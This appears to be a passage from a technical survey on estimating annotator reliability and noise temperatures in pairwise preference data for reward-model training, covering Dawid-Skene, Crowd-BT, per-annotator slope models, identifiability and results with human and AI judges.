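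Shared biases are a worse problem, because they produce estimates that look reliable but are wrong. Suppose that Sam and Tom both tend to favor longer responses, and that this raises their agreement from 52% to 60% without changing how often either of them is right. The formula then gives Priya an accuracy of 68% and Sam and Tom 72% each. If Sam and Tom gave identical labels, it would give Priya 58% and the other two 100%. Walter and Irwig note that similar training can have this effect on doctors. AI judges built on the same language model are an obvious risk.

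Labels from three annotators can't show whether their errors are independent, because estimating the annotators' accuracies and the share of true A labels uses all the information in the labels. In one of Walter and Irwig's examples, three readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men. The model estimated that one reader missed 36% of the cases of pleural thickening, compared with 24% and 25% for the others. That reader may have been less accurate, or the other two may have made the same mistakes. A fourth annotator would make it possible to test for independence, though the test may have little power. Gold questions give a more direct check on shared biases if their answers come from outside the group.

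### Learning a classifier and the annotators' accuracies together

Dawid-Skene treats comparisons as unrelated, although similar responses often deserve similar judgments. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, use this similarity by training a classifier while estimating the annotators' error rates. They applied the method to medical images in which several radiologists had judged whether a suspicious region was cancerous.

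The classifier's prediction pᵢ for item i replaces the fixed share π_A. The E-step combines this prediction with the annotators' labels. The M-step updates the error rates as before and retrains the classifier on the resulting probabilities instead of on definite labels. For preferences, the classifier can be a reward model with pᵢ = σ(Δᵢ), where Δᵢ is the reward gap in comparison i. In the example with Priya, Sam and Tom, the votes give odds of 4 to 1 for A. If the reward model gives odds of 4 to 1 for B, the two cancel and the probability of A is 50%.

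In Raykar and colleagues' experiments, this joint training produced better classifiers and better labels than estimating the labels first and then training on them. It also reduces the need for overlap, because the classifier links comparisons that different people labeled. But the classifier can also learn the annotators' errors. If most annotators favor long responses, the reward model will too, and its predictions will then make those annotators look more accurate.

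### Crowd-BT

Crowd-BT adds reliability to the Bradley-Terry model directly. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, give each annotator k a number ηₖ between 0 and 1 and set

P(k prefers A) = ηₖ σ(Δ) + (1 − ηₖ) σ(−Δ)

One can read the formula as a two-stage process. A Bradley-Terry comparison produces a winner, and the annotator then reports that winner with probability ηₖ and the loser otherwise, so the flip rate is 1 − ηₖ. At ηₖ = 1 the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At ηₖ = 0.5 it gives a probability of 50% for every reward gap, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the rewards. Below 0.5, the labels count as evidence for the opposite preference.

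Crowd-BT is close to Raykar and colleagues' method with a reward model as the classifier and one accuracy per annotator. But when several people label the same comparison, Raykar and colleagues assume a single hidden winner, so perfectly reliable annotators always agree. Crowd-BT instead draws a new winner for each label, so even annotators with ηₖ = 1 disagree half the time when the gap is zero.

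To fit the model, Chen and colleagues alternate between updating the rewards and updating the reliabilities. They also add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, which keeps the rewards finite.

Their simulations used 100 objects and 100 annotators of varying accuracy. Ten annotators labeled each of 400 pairs. The table gives the percentage of object pairs that each method ordered correctly, for four of the six annotator groups they tried.

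| Average accuracy | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, all ηₖ start at 1 | Crowd-BT, ηₖ start from five gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 67% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 50% | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 33% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

Crowd-BT gains little when nearly everyone is accurate and much more when accuracy varies widely around a lower average. In the last row, most annotators are worse than chance, so starting from ηₖ = 1 leads to the mirror-image solution, in which the ranking is almost completely reversed. Five gold questions per annotator are enough to prevent this.

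Another simulation tested different ways of dividing 4,000 labels among pairs, with annotators who averaged 67% accuracy. With one label on each of 4,000 pairs, Crowd-BT put 95.5% of object pairs in the right order, compared with 84.9% for Bradley-Terry. With 20 labels on each of 200 pairs, the figures were 79.3% and 74.5%. Crowd-BT doesn't need repeated labels on the same pair, because each object appears in many pairs and its score can be used to compare annotators who labeled different ones. A reward model has to make this comparison through the features that responses share.

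These simulated annotators chose the better object with the same probability whether the pair was close or not. The experiments therefore don't show how Crowd-BT performs when people make most of their errors on close pairs.

Chen and colleagues also tested Crowd-BT on real judgments by asking 624 crowdworkers which of two text passages was harder to read. They collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents with known reading levels. At the regularization strength that worked best for all but one method, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for Bradley-Terry and 66.9% for Bradley-Terry fitted to majority votes. A model with a separate noise scale for each annotator, related to the slope models in the next section, reached 68.6%. Crowd-BT estimated that about half of the workers were perfect, but workers gave only about 20 labels each, so some of these estimates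 probably reflect too little data.

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, returned to the reading data and added simulated workers who always chose the first passage. As the number of these workers grew, accuracy stayed stable only for their model, factorBT, which includes a term for position. Crowd-BT can only represent such workers as random, with ηₖ near 0.5. But Bugakova and colleagues found that Crowd-BT was more stable than factorBT when two kinds of biased workers compared search results.

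For reward training, the main advantage of Crowd-BT over Dawid-Skene is that it keeps a reward scale. Dawid-Skene produces a probability that A is better, which measures confidence in the label, not the size of the difference. With enough annotators, this probability approaches 1 whether the reward gap is 0.1 or 5. Training on the resulting labels, like training on majority labels, discards the evidence about the size of each gap.

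### Errors that do not disappear at large gaps

Dawid-Skene and Crowd-BT both include an error rate for each annotator that doesn't depend on how obvious the answer is. Dawid-Skene applies this rate to every comparison with the same true label. In Crowd-BT, the chance of a correct label rises with the score gap between the two items but never exceeds ηₖ. The table compares three annotators who are each right 82% of the time at a gap of 2.2.

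| Model of the annotator | Gap 1.1 | Gap 2.2 | Gap 4.4 | Gap 8.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene, accuracy 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Crowd-BT, η = 0.9 | 70% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Slope of 0.69 | 68% | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

When annotators err mostly on close pairs, Dawid-Skene chooses sensible labels but gets the confidence wrong. Suppose Priya, Sam and Tom have slopes of 1, 0.18 and 0.18, so their accuracies at a gap of 2.2 are 90%, 60% and 60%. When Priya votes for A and the others vote for B, the probability that A is better is 59% at a gap of 0.55, 80% at 2.2 and 94% at 4.4. Dawid-Skene gives 80% for all three pairs.

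Varying difficulty also makes annotators look more accurate than they are. Three equally skilled people who are right on 95% of easy comparisons and 55% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, have an average accuracy of 75%. Because any two of them are nearly always both right on the easy comparisons, they agree on 70.5% of all comparisons, and the agreement formula gives each person an estimated accuracy of 82%. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge the same effect in medical images, where almost all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer. Joglekar and colleagues consider the resulting correlation small and found their method still useful on real data.

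Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), the method behind the reliability scores for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, estimates those scores with Dawid-Skene before using them in training. Huang and colleagues argue that, because Dawid-Skene estimates error rates and true labels jointly, the scores "account for the difficulty of comparison tasks" and so do not unfairly penalize annotators with many ambiguous comparisons.

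A simple case without ties shows that this is wrong in general. Suppose every annotator in two teams has a slope of 1. One team labels only pairs with a gap of 2.2 and is right 90% of the time. The other labels only pairs with a gap of 0.4 and is right 60% of the time. Every assumption of Dawid-Skene holds within each team, so with enough overlapping labels it will correctly estimate accuracies of 90% and 60%. The annotators are equally reliable, but the estimates differ by 30 percentage points because the teams labeled different pairs. The model gives each annotator one confusion matrix for all comparisons, so it can't attribute the difference to the pairs.

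Joint estimation gives some protection when labels are few. If the votes on a comparison leave the true label at 50–50, an annotator gets half credit for either answer. But the half credit reflects uncertainty about the true label, so it disappears as more labels make that label clear, even if the comparison is hard.

RGPO also allows the true label to be "tie", which can account for some close pairs. On MultiPref, it classified 29.0% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12.3% when all annotators had equal weight. However, accuracy on ties counts toward the reliability score, so an annotator who detects a slight difference and picks the better response loses credit if the model classifies the pair as a tie.

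Random assignment largely avoids the problem, because each annotator then gets a similar mix of easy and hard comparisons. When a project matches annotators to topics, the model needs an explicit term for difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, a model with such a term, in which annotator m labels item i correctly with probability σ(αₘβᵢ). The annotator's ability is αₘ, and βᵢ is higher for easier items. If βᵢ is the size of the reward gap, αₘ is the annotator's slope. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* estimates such slopes together with the rewards, also by EM.

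## Estimating a noise temperature for each annotator

For annotators who make most of their errors on close pairs, the chance of an error has to depend on the reward gap. The simplest model of this kind uses the same rewards for everyone and a separate slope γₖ for each annotator k:

P(k prefers i to j) = σ( γₖ(rᵢ − rⱼ) )

The noise temperature of annotator k is τₖ = 1/γₖ, where γₖ is the annotator's slope. With enough overlap between annotators, the labels determine both the rewards and the slopes, apart from a choice of unit and sign.

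### Errors that fade as the gap grows

The slope model is sensitive to careless slips because it assumes that errors become very rare at large gaps, whereas a constant flip rate produces them at every gap. Suppose an annotator has a slope of 2 but also reports the opposite label by accident 5% of the time. If half of the pairs have a gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of 4, the slope that best fits the labels is 0.82. The estimate is less than half the true slope because a slope of 2 predicts almost no errors at a gap of 4, so even a few slips there lower it sharply.

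Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, treat such slips differently. In their method, BBQ, an annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise picks at random. This is Crowd-BT restricted to annotators who do no worse than chance, with η = (1 + q)/2. The fit weights each label by the probability that it was not a random pick. For an annotator with q = 0.8, a label that agrees with a 95% preference gets a weight of 0.88, and one that contradicts it gets 0.29.

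The slope model is older than preference training for chatbots. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) adds a random error to each item's score and divides annotator k's errors by γₖ. With Gumbel errors, this gives the formula above. Because each error belongs to a single item, the model also covers rankings of several responses, which Crowd-BT can't easily handle.

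### What the labels determine

Suppose one annotator prefers A to B 88% of the time and another does so 55% of the time. Their log odds are 2.0 and 0.2, so the first annotator's slope is ten times the second's, whatever the gap between A and B is. The gap could be 1, with slopes of 2 and 0.2, or 2, with slopes of 1 and 0.1.

Xu and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of ambiguity. Their theorem assumes that at least two items differ in reward and that the probabilities are available for every pair and every annotator. If two sets of rewards and slopes, (r, γ) and (r̃, γ̃), give the same probabilities throughout, then there are constants a ≠ 0 and b such that

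r̃ᵢ = a·rᵢ + b and γ̃ₖ = γₖ/a

For annotator k, equal probabilities mean that γₖ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = γ̃ₖ(r̃ᵢ − r̃ⱼ), so the new reward gaps are the old ones multiplied by γₖ/γ̃ₖ. Because all annotators share the same rewards, this ratio must be the same for everyone, and it equals the constant a.

The constant a can be negative. Flipping the sign of every reward and every slope leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a ranking and its reverse fit the labels equally well. Xu and colleagues rule this out by requiring positive slopes. An adversarial annotator then gets a slope near zero, so their labels have little effect on the fit instead of being used in reverse. If most annotators are adversarial, the estimated ranking is still reversed.

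Jin and colleagues allow negative slopes but start the fit with every slope at 1, which assumes that most annotators are trustworthy. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which ranks language models from Chatbot Arena votes, requires the slopes to sum to 1. When they removed this constraint and fitted the same votes from five random starting points, two runs produced one ranking and three produced its reverse. A policy trained on a reversed reward would learn to give the worst responses. A project that allows negative slopes should therefore check the sign with a few gold questions.

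### The unit depends on the pool

The shift b does not affect the policy, but the size of a does, and developers have to fix it by convention. Xu and colleagues set the geometric mean of the slopes to 1. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests an average of 1, and am-ELO uses a sum of 1.

Under all three rules, the unit of reward can change when annotators join or leave. Xu and colleagues report slopes for a pool of eight AI judges, ranging from 0.046 for a judge close to guessing to 3.51 for the most reliable. The table shows how changing the pool would affect every learned reward gap if each judge behaved as before.

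| Rule for the slopes | The noisiest judge leaves | Eight similar judges join |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of 1 | gaps grow by 55% | no change |
| Average of 1 | gaps grow by 14% | no change |
| Sum of 1 | almost no change | gaps double |

The KL coefficient λ has to change by the same factor to keep the policy unchanged. With the geometric mean, removing the noisiest judge means raising λ from 0.1 to about 0.155.

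Two other conventions avoid this. A project can set the slope to 1 for one annotator who has many labels and stays in the pool. Or it can rescale the rewards to a variance of 1 on a fixed set of responses, much as Ziegler and colleagues did for the reference model's output.

### Fitting rewards and slopes together

Let y be 1 if the annotator prefers i to j and 0 otherwise. The derivatives of the log likelihood are

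∂ℓ/∂rᵢ = Σ γₖ [ y − σ(γₖ(rᵢ − rⱼ)) ]

∂ℓ/∂γₖ = Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ) [ y − σ(γₖ(rᵢ − rⱼ)) ]

The first sum is over the comparisons involving item i, written so that i comes first. The second sum is over annotator k's comparisons. The term in brackets is the difference between the label and its predicted probability.

The slope multiplies this difference in the derivative with respect to the reward. If two labels are equally surprising, one from an annotator with a slope of 2 contributes ten times as much to the reward's gradient as one from an annotator with a slope of 0.2. The reward gap multiplies the difference in the derivative with respect to the slope, so labels on close pairs hardly affect the slope.

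The slope therefore depends on how well an annotator's labels agree with the learned rewards. Liu and colleagues prove that when two annotators label the same pairs, the one with the higher slope has the higher sum of (rᵢ − rⱼ)·y. Xu and colleagues caution that a slope measures sensitivity to the learned ranking, not correctness.

Jin and colleagues show that the loss is convex in the rewards when the slopes are fixed, and convex in the slopes when the rewards are fixed. It is not convex in both together. The loss depends on the reward gap multiplied by the slope, and this product is 1 both for a gap of 2 with a slope of 0.5 and for a gap of 0.5 with a slope of 2. Halfway between these two points, the gap and the slope are both 1.25, so the product is about 1.56. If a product of 1 fits the labels best, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, which is impossible for a convex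 function.

This suggests a fit that alternates between two easier problems:

1. Set all the slopes to 1.
2. Hold the slopes fixed and update the rewards, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with each gap multiplied by the annotator's slope.
3. Hold the rewards fixed and update each slope by logistic regression of that annotator's labels on the reward gaps.
4. Rescale the slopes to follow the chosen rule, rescale the rewards to match, and return to step 2.

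Jin and colleagues take a single gradient step on the rewards and then one on the slopes, instead of solving each problem completely. They prove that the estimates approach the true values at a steady rate, up to sampling error, if they start close enough. Xu and colleagues update all the parameters at once and use the logarithm of each slope, which keeps the slopes positive. Like EM, either method can miss the best solution, so comparing results from several starting points is worthwhile.

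### How precise a slope is

If the true rewards are available and annotator k labels n pairs with a gap of Δ, the standard error of the estimated slope is approximately

1 / √( n Δ² P(1 − P) )

where P is the probability of a correct label. At a gap of 1 and a slope of 1, P is 0.731 and each label contributes 0.197 to the sum under the square root. With 100 labels the standard error is 1/√19.7, or about 0.23, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.56 to 1.44. The table gives the standard error for an annotator with a slope of 1 at other gaps and numbers of labels.

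| Gap | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 2.4 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The estimated temperature of an average MultiPref annotator, who gave about 184 labels, would have a standard error of 0.17 if every reward gap were 1. The real error is larger because the rewards are also estimates.

For the noisiest annotators, noise temperatures are harder to estimate than slopes. With 100 labels at a gap of 1, an estimated slope of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.2. One standard error either side covers slopes from 0 to 0.4, or temperatures from 2.5 to infinity. It is safer to estimate and average slopes and convert to temperatures only at the end.

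Estimates for annotators with few labels need shrinkage, which pulls them toward the group's. One way to do this is to assume the logarithms of the slopes follow a normal distribution. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about two thirds of annotators have slopes between 0.6 and 1.65. The table shows the effect of this prior on annotators who label pairs with a gap of 1.

| Correct labels | Slope from labels alone | Slope with the prior |
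|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | infinite | 2.5 |
| 18 of 20 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 90 of 100 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The prior has a large effect on the annotators with 20 labels and little on the one with 100. Its standard deviation can be estimated from the data as the spread in slopes that remains after allowing for sampling error. If that spread is zero, every annotator gets the same slope and the method reduces to pooling. BBQ also uses a prior to shrink its quality parameter q.

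The alternative is to drop annotators with few labels, which can discard much of the data. For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues kept only annotators with at least 50 votes. That left 42 people and 4,321 votes from a dataset of 33,000.

### Results with human annotators

Jin and colleagues simulated nine annotators comparing 20 items with scores between 0 and 1. Three of the annotators were usually more accurate than the other six. They measured each ranking by its Kendall correlation with the true one. This correlation is the share of item pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table gives averages over 100 trials.

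| Slopes of the three and the six | Pooled | Crowd-BT | Slope model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.880 |
| 10 and 2.5 | 0.919 | 0.943 | 0.945 |
| 2.5 and 0.25 | 0.671 | 0.764 | 0.769 |
| 10 and 0.25 | 0.812 | 0.933 | 0.934 |
| 2.5 and 0.25, with a third of each group adversarial | 0.323 | 0.742 | 0.766 |

Pooling does much worse when the slopes differ tenfold or more. But Crowd-BT almost matches the slope model, even though the simulated labels follow the slope model exactly. For ranking items, allowing for unequal annotators matters more than whether the model uses a flip rate or a slope.

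The same study found similar results on real data. On the reading-difficulty judgments that Chen and colleagues collected, the correlations were 0.347 for pooling, 0.374 for Crowd-BT and 0.376 for the slope model. Jin and colleagues also asked 199 crowdworkers which of two countries had the larger population. Of the 105 pairs among 15 countries, pooling ordered 92 correctly, Crowd-BT 93 and the slope model 94. These figures use the best regularization strength for each method.

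On Chatbot Arena votes, am-ELO predicted outcomes only slightly better than a pooled fit. Liu and colleagues measured the probability that each method gives a higher predicted chance of winning to a random win than to a random loss. It was 0.750 for the pooled fit and 0.758 for am-ELO, with a spread of about 0.007 for each.

Am-ELO helped much more in tests where the votes of up to half of the annotators were altered. One test reversed the votes, another turned each win into a tie or a loss at random, and a third mixed several kinds of change. With Am-ELO, about 30% as many model pairs changed order as with a pooled fit. Nearly all the altered annotators had slopes below zero, which made them easy to identify. An annotator who only guesses would have a slope near zero and be harder to tell from an honest but noisy one.

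Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on eight datasets or parts of datasets. One was a study of 28 image compression models, run through Mabyduck, an evaluation company where two of the researchers worked. Some of the annotators had passed checks of their vision and screens. The researchers resampled the annotators 10,000 times and counted how often each method put the official winner first.

| Annotators | Winner first: pooled | Winner first: BBQ | Kendall correlation: pooled | Kendall correlation: BBQ |
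|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 99.9% | 0.921 | 0.920 |
| All | 75.3% | 99.3% | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 61.4% | 0.837 | 0.843 |

With unscreened annotators, BBQ was much better at finding the winner, though the overall ranking hardly changed. Screening made even more difference, as pooled labels from screened annotators identified the winner far more often than BBQ did with unscreened ones.

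### Results with AI judges

AI judges can report a probability for each preference as well as a definite choice. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) fit these probabilities with a noise temperature for each judge, a method they call BT-σ. Their judges were eight small open-weight models, which compared article summaries from SummEval and chatbot replies from Topical-Chat. The table gives the rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four qualities such as coherence and relevance.

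| Labels | Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite choices | Pooled | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Definite choices | Crowd-BT | 48.4 | not tested |
| Definite choices | Temperature for each judge | 48.3 | 60.2 |
| Probabilities | Pooled | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Probabilities | Supervised temperature scaling | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| Probabilities | BT-σ | 50.5 | 59.9 |

BT-σ beats Crowd-BT by about two points on SummEval, but Crowd-BT can use only definite choices, not probabilities. When both use definite choices, they tie. Most of BT-σ's advantage therefore comes from using probabilities.

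Supervised temperature scaling sets a temperature for each judge and quality by comparing the judge's probabilities with human judgments. Qian and colleagues chose these temperatures on the test data, which should have helped this method, yet BT-σ did slightly better without any human labels. One reason may be that supervised scaling is tuned to make the probabilities accurate, while BT-σ finds the temperatures and ranking that best explain all the judges' outputs together.

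The estimated slopes tracked consistency more closely than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely a judge's preferences formed cycles and 0.72 with how well the judge agreed with human scores on SummEval. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges shared a liking for long answers, those judges would look reliable. The slopes also depend on how much confidence a judge reports, so a judge that always prefers the better response but never reports more than 55% confidence gets a low slope.

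Xu and colleagues had ten AI judges compare answers from 20 language models in Chatbot Arena conversations, then compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.970 for pooling and 0.996 for the slope model. Three swaps of neighboring models would also give a correlation of about 0.996. GPT-4 ranked third under pooling and first under the slope model, but its lead over the next model was 0.003, with a confidence interval of about 0.21 on either side of each score, so the change at the top could be chance.

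They also built the pool of eight judges described earlier, choosing two as high-quality and six as weaker. The slope model's rank correlation with a reference ranking was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for pooling. The reference came from fitting the slope model to the full dataset, so the comparison favors the slope model. The two high-quality judges got the highest slopes, 3.51 and 2.91, though one of the weaker judges was close behind at 2.84.

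One apparent gain in precision from the slope model comes largely from the choice of unit. In a comparison of 45 models, Xu and colleagues report average confidence interval widths of 0.185 for the slope model and 0.211 for pooling. But the scores span 1.84 from best to worst in the slope model and 2.21 with pooling. Relative to that range, the slope model's intervals are slightly wider, at 10.1% compared with 9.5%. Narrow pooled intervals are also less trustworthy, because they contain the true score too rarely when annotators' slopes differ.

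### When pooling is nearly as good

A short calculation shows how much there is to gain. For small gaps, with each annotator supplying the same number of labels, a pooled fit extracts only a fraction of the information about the order of two responses that a fit with the correct slopes would:

mean(γ)² / mean(γ²)

Pooling effectively uses 90% of the labels for annotators with slopes of 1 and 2, 67% for the eight AI judges, and 60% for the careful and careless annotators with slopes of 2 and 0.2.

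The slopes also have to be estimated, which uses up some of the gain. Xie and colleagues prove that the slope model gives more precise scores than pooling whenever slopes differ, but the proof applies only to large samples. With few labels, the results are mixed:

- Qian and colleagues found no gain for BT-σ over pooled probabilities with three judges on Topical-Chat (58.9 and 59.0), though it gained two points with two judges and nearly three with five.
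- BBQ and pooling performed similarly when Aczel and colleagues had few annotators or few labels from each. On an image dataset labeled by only five people, probably experts, pooling gave the better overall ranking.
- Xu and colleagues found that spreading a small number of comparisons over more judges can make the ranking worse, since each judge's slope then rests on fewer labels.

Fitting a separate slope for each annotator is most useful when reliability varies severalfold and each one has at least about a hundred labels on pairs that are not too close in quality. With less data, strong shrinkage or plain pooling is reasonable.

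These studies may understate the benefit for policy training, because most measure only the order of the items. A rank correlation doesn't measure how much pooling compresses the large gaps between items.

### From ranked items to a reward model

Most of this evidence comes from ranking a fixed set of items that annotators compare many times. In Xu and colleagues' study of 45 models, each model appeared in about 1,600 comparisons. A response in a preference dataset, however, often appears in only one comparison, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared.

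The change to the formula is small. A neural network r(x, y) replaces the table of scores, and the loss for a label from annotator k becomes

− log σ( γₖ [ r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ] )

In their work on gold questions, Liu and colleagues describe annotators of prompt-response pairs this way, with a slope from 0 for guessing to 1 for full commitment. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning, similarly replaces the difference between item scores with the difference in learned reward between two recorded sequences of behavior. After training, the developer discards the slopes and scores new responses with r alone.

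The statistical guarantees don't carry over as easily, because Xu and colleagues' proofs assume a fixed number of items and a growing number of comparisons of each. A large reward model can memorize its training labels and assign a large reward gap in favor of whichever response the annotator chose, so even someone who guesses appears to have a high slope. To avoid this, developers can divide the comparisons into several parts and estimate slopes on each part with a reward model trained on the others.

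The network may also lack the features that a good annotator uses. Suppose the true reward gap is the sum of a difference in style, which the network can detect, and a difference in factual accuracy, which it can't. In every pair, response A is better in style by 1, and the accuracy difference is equally likely to be 2 in favor of A or 2 in favor of B. An expert with a slope of 1 on the true reward chooses A 61% of the time, so the expert's fitted slope on style alone is 0.45. An annotator who judges only style, with a slope of 1, gets a fitted slope of 1. The fit would give the expert less than half the weight of the annotator who ignores accuracy.

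Finally, the identifiability theorem assumes that all annotators could compare the same items. If one group labels only coding prompts and another only medical ones, each group has its own constant a, and the prompt scale factors can absorb the difference in slopes. Setting the pool's average slope to 1 doesn't help, since it fixes one constant and leaves the ratio of the two groups' constants undetermined. The project needs some annotators to label both kinds of prompt, so that their labels link the two scales. Even then, the link is valid only if each of those annotators has the same slope on both kinds, and a doctor may be much less reliable on code.

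## When the noise depends on the prompt

An annotator can be reliable on some prompts and not on others, and on some prompts almost no one is reliable. One slope per annotator can't describe either case. The slope has to depend on the prompt, and sometimes on the pair of responses, which makes it much harder to separate from the reward gap.

### Near-ties and hidden differences

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 55% of the time on each of two prompts. One prompt asks for a thank-you note, and the two notes are about equally good. The other asks for dosage instructions, and B contains a dangerous error that few annotators notice. The log odds are 0.2 in both cases, which could come from a gap of 0.2 and a slope of 1 for the notes, and a gap of 4 and a slope of 0.05 for the dosage instructions.

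This is Xing's distinction between close pairs and hidden differences. A Bradley-Terry fit learns a gap of 0.2 for both. With λ = 1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the trained policy gives the dangerous instructions 45% of the time, compared with 2% under the true reward. More labels would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise. Xing therefore advises being especially suspicious of near-even splits on pairs that matter for safety.

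Hidden differences also undermine a common rule for choosing what to label next, which sends more labels to pairs with preference rates near 50% because their labels are the least predictable. If the slope γ is known, one label's information about the gap is γ²P(1 − P), where P is the preference rate. This is about 0.25 for the notes and 0.0006 for the instructions, or about 400 times less. The rule can therefore send most of the labels to pairs that annotators can't judge. Repeating labels doesn't raise the slope, but giving annotators more time or an expert's help would.

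### Why labels alone cannot decide

If every pair can have its own slope, many sets of rewards fit the same preference rates perfectly. Suppose the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C, and 0.8 for A over C. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit them with a slope of 0.4 on every pair. Rewards of 10, 1 and 0 also fit them, with slopes of 0.044, 0.4 and 0.08. Xing proves that any rewards that order each pair as the majority does will fit, given suitable slopes.

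The ambiguity is worse if annotators also have defaults, which are shifts in the log odds unrelated to the reward. If each pair can have any default, every possible reward fits the labels, including one that reverses the true order. A possible example of a default comes from the perceptual task that Xing reanalyzed, where each extra second of looking at one option rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as one step in quality. People may look longer at what they are about to choose, so this doesn't prove that looking caused the choice.

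Most of this freedom disappears if there are no defaults and all pairs on a prompt share a single slope. The labels then determine the order of the responses and the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards, but not the prompt scale factor a(x), because a change in the slope can offset any rescaling of the rewards.

The Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely data can determine several unknowns at once, shows the same thing locally. For one label, the matrix for the gap and the slope is P(1 − P) times

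| | Gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | γ² | γΔ |
| Slope | γΔ | Δ² |

The bottom row is the top row multiplied by Δ/γ, so the matrix has rank one and contains information about only the product γΔ. If the gap Δ rises by 1% and the slope γ falls by 1%, the product stays the same to first order, and the information about such a change is zero. A thousand labels on the pair multiply the matrix by a thousand, which still leaves that information at zero. A Bayesian prior or a penalty on large rewards will make a fit return a single answer, but the split between gap and slope will come from the prior or penalty rather than from the labels.

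### When one annotator labels the whole prompt

The same problem arises when annotators are consistent across prompts but only one of them labels each prompt, because each prompt's slope is then the slope of whoever labeled it. If the careful annotator labels the coding prompts and the careless one labels the medical prompts, the labels look the same as if both annotators were equally reliable and the gaps on the coding prompts were ten times as large.

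Annotators who label both kinds of prompt can link the two scales only if their slopes stay the same. Suppose the careful and careless annotators both label a coding pair, with log odds of 2 and 0.2, and then a medical pair, with log odds of 1 and 0.1. If their slopes are fixed, the gap between the medical responses is half the gap between the coding responses. But the gaps could also be equal, with both annotators half as reliable on medical questions. If their log odds had fallen by different factors, the data would show that at least one slope had changed. When a prompt is equally confusing for everyone, all the log odds shrink by the same factor, so the labels from shared annotators can't show that the slopes have changed.

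### Shared features of the reward

Another way to link prompts is to assume that the same features determine the reward on all of them. Suppose each factual error lowers the reward by the same amount on every prompt. If one extra error produces log odds of 2 on coding prompts and 0.2 on medical prompts, the slopes must differ tenfold.

This works only if errors are equally serious in every domain, and a medical error may well be five times as serious as a coding error. Developers could add a separate feature for medical errors, but its weight would account for the difference in slopes and the ambiguity would return. A large neural network can learn such features on its own. For most reward models, the assumption of shared features therefore depends on the architecture and regularization, which makes it hard to inspect.

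### A slope that depends on context

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate a slope from features that might predict reliability. With c for the context of a label, their model is

P(A preferred) = σ( γ(c)·Δ ), where γ(c) = ψ₀(c) + wᵀψ(c)

The reward is also linear, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ is a known set of features of the prompt and response. Here ψ₀ and ψ are known features of the context, which could be a prompt's topic or length, or facts about the annotator. The weights w and θ have to be learned.

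The fixed component ψ₀ has no weight of its own, so it sets the scale. Without ψ₀, doubling w and halving θ would leave every probability unchanged. Including ψ₀ prevents this unless ψ₀ is itself a combination of the features in ψ, because doubling the slope would require 2ψ₀.

The fitting algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the reward weights θ and one on the slope weights w. Jin and colleagues alternated in the same way for a fixed set of items. Liu and colleagues prove a similar convergence result for their model and derive confidence intervals for the rewards that account for uncertainty in the slopes. Their proofs require the slope's features and the reward's features to be only weakly coupled. In their language model setting, the context describes the annotator and is independent of the prompt and the responses. If the context were the prompt itself, that independence would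 fail, because the prompt also enters the reward.

The simulations drew the context c from a standard normal distribution and set the slope to c + c²/3 + c³/2. This is negative whenever c is negative, so half of the simulated annotators tended to choose the worse response. The algorithm still recovered the weights, with errors that fell as the data grew. Over 2,000 trials with 200 to 600 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals for the weights contained the true values 94.8% to 95.8% of the time. Coverage for the rewards of particular responses was as low as 91.7% in small samples but reached about 95% at 600 comparisons.

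For a test on real data, Liu and colleagues turned scores from PRISM into 42,306 comparisons. The context was a 38-feature profile of the annotator, including age, education and familiarity with language models. The slope was 0.28 higher than the baseline group's for annotators aged 55 to 64, and 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models. Fluent English added only 0.009. All three differences were statistically significant.

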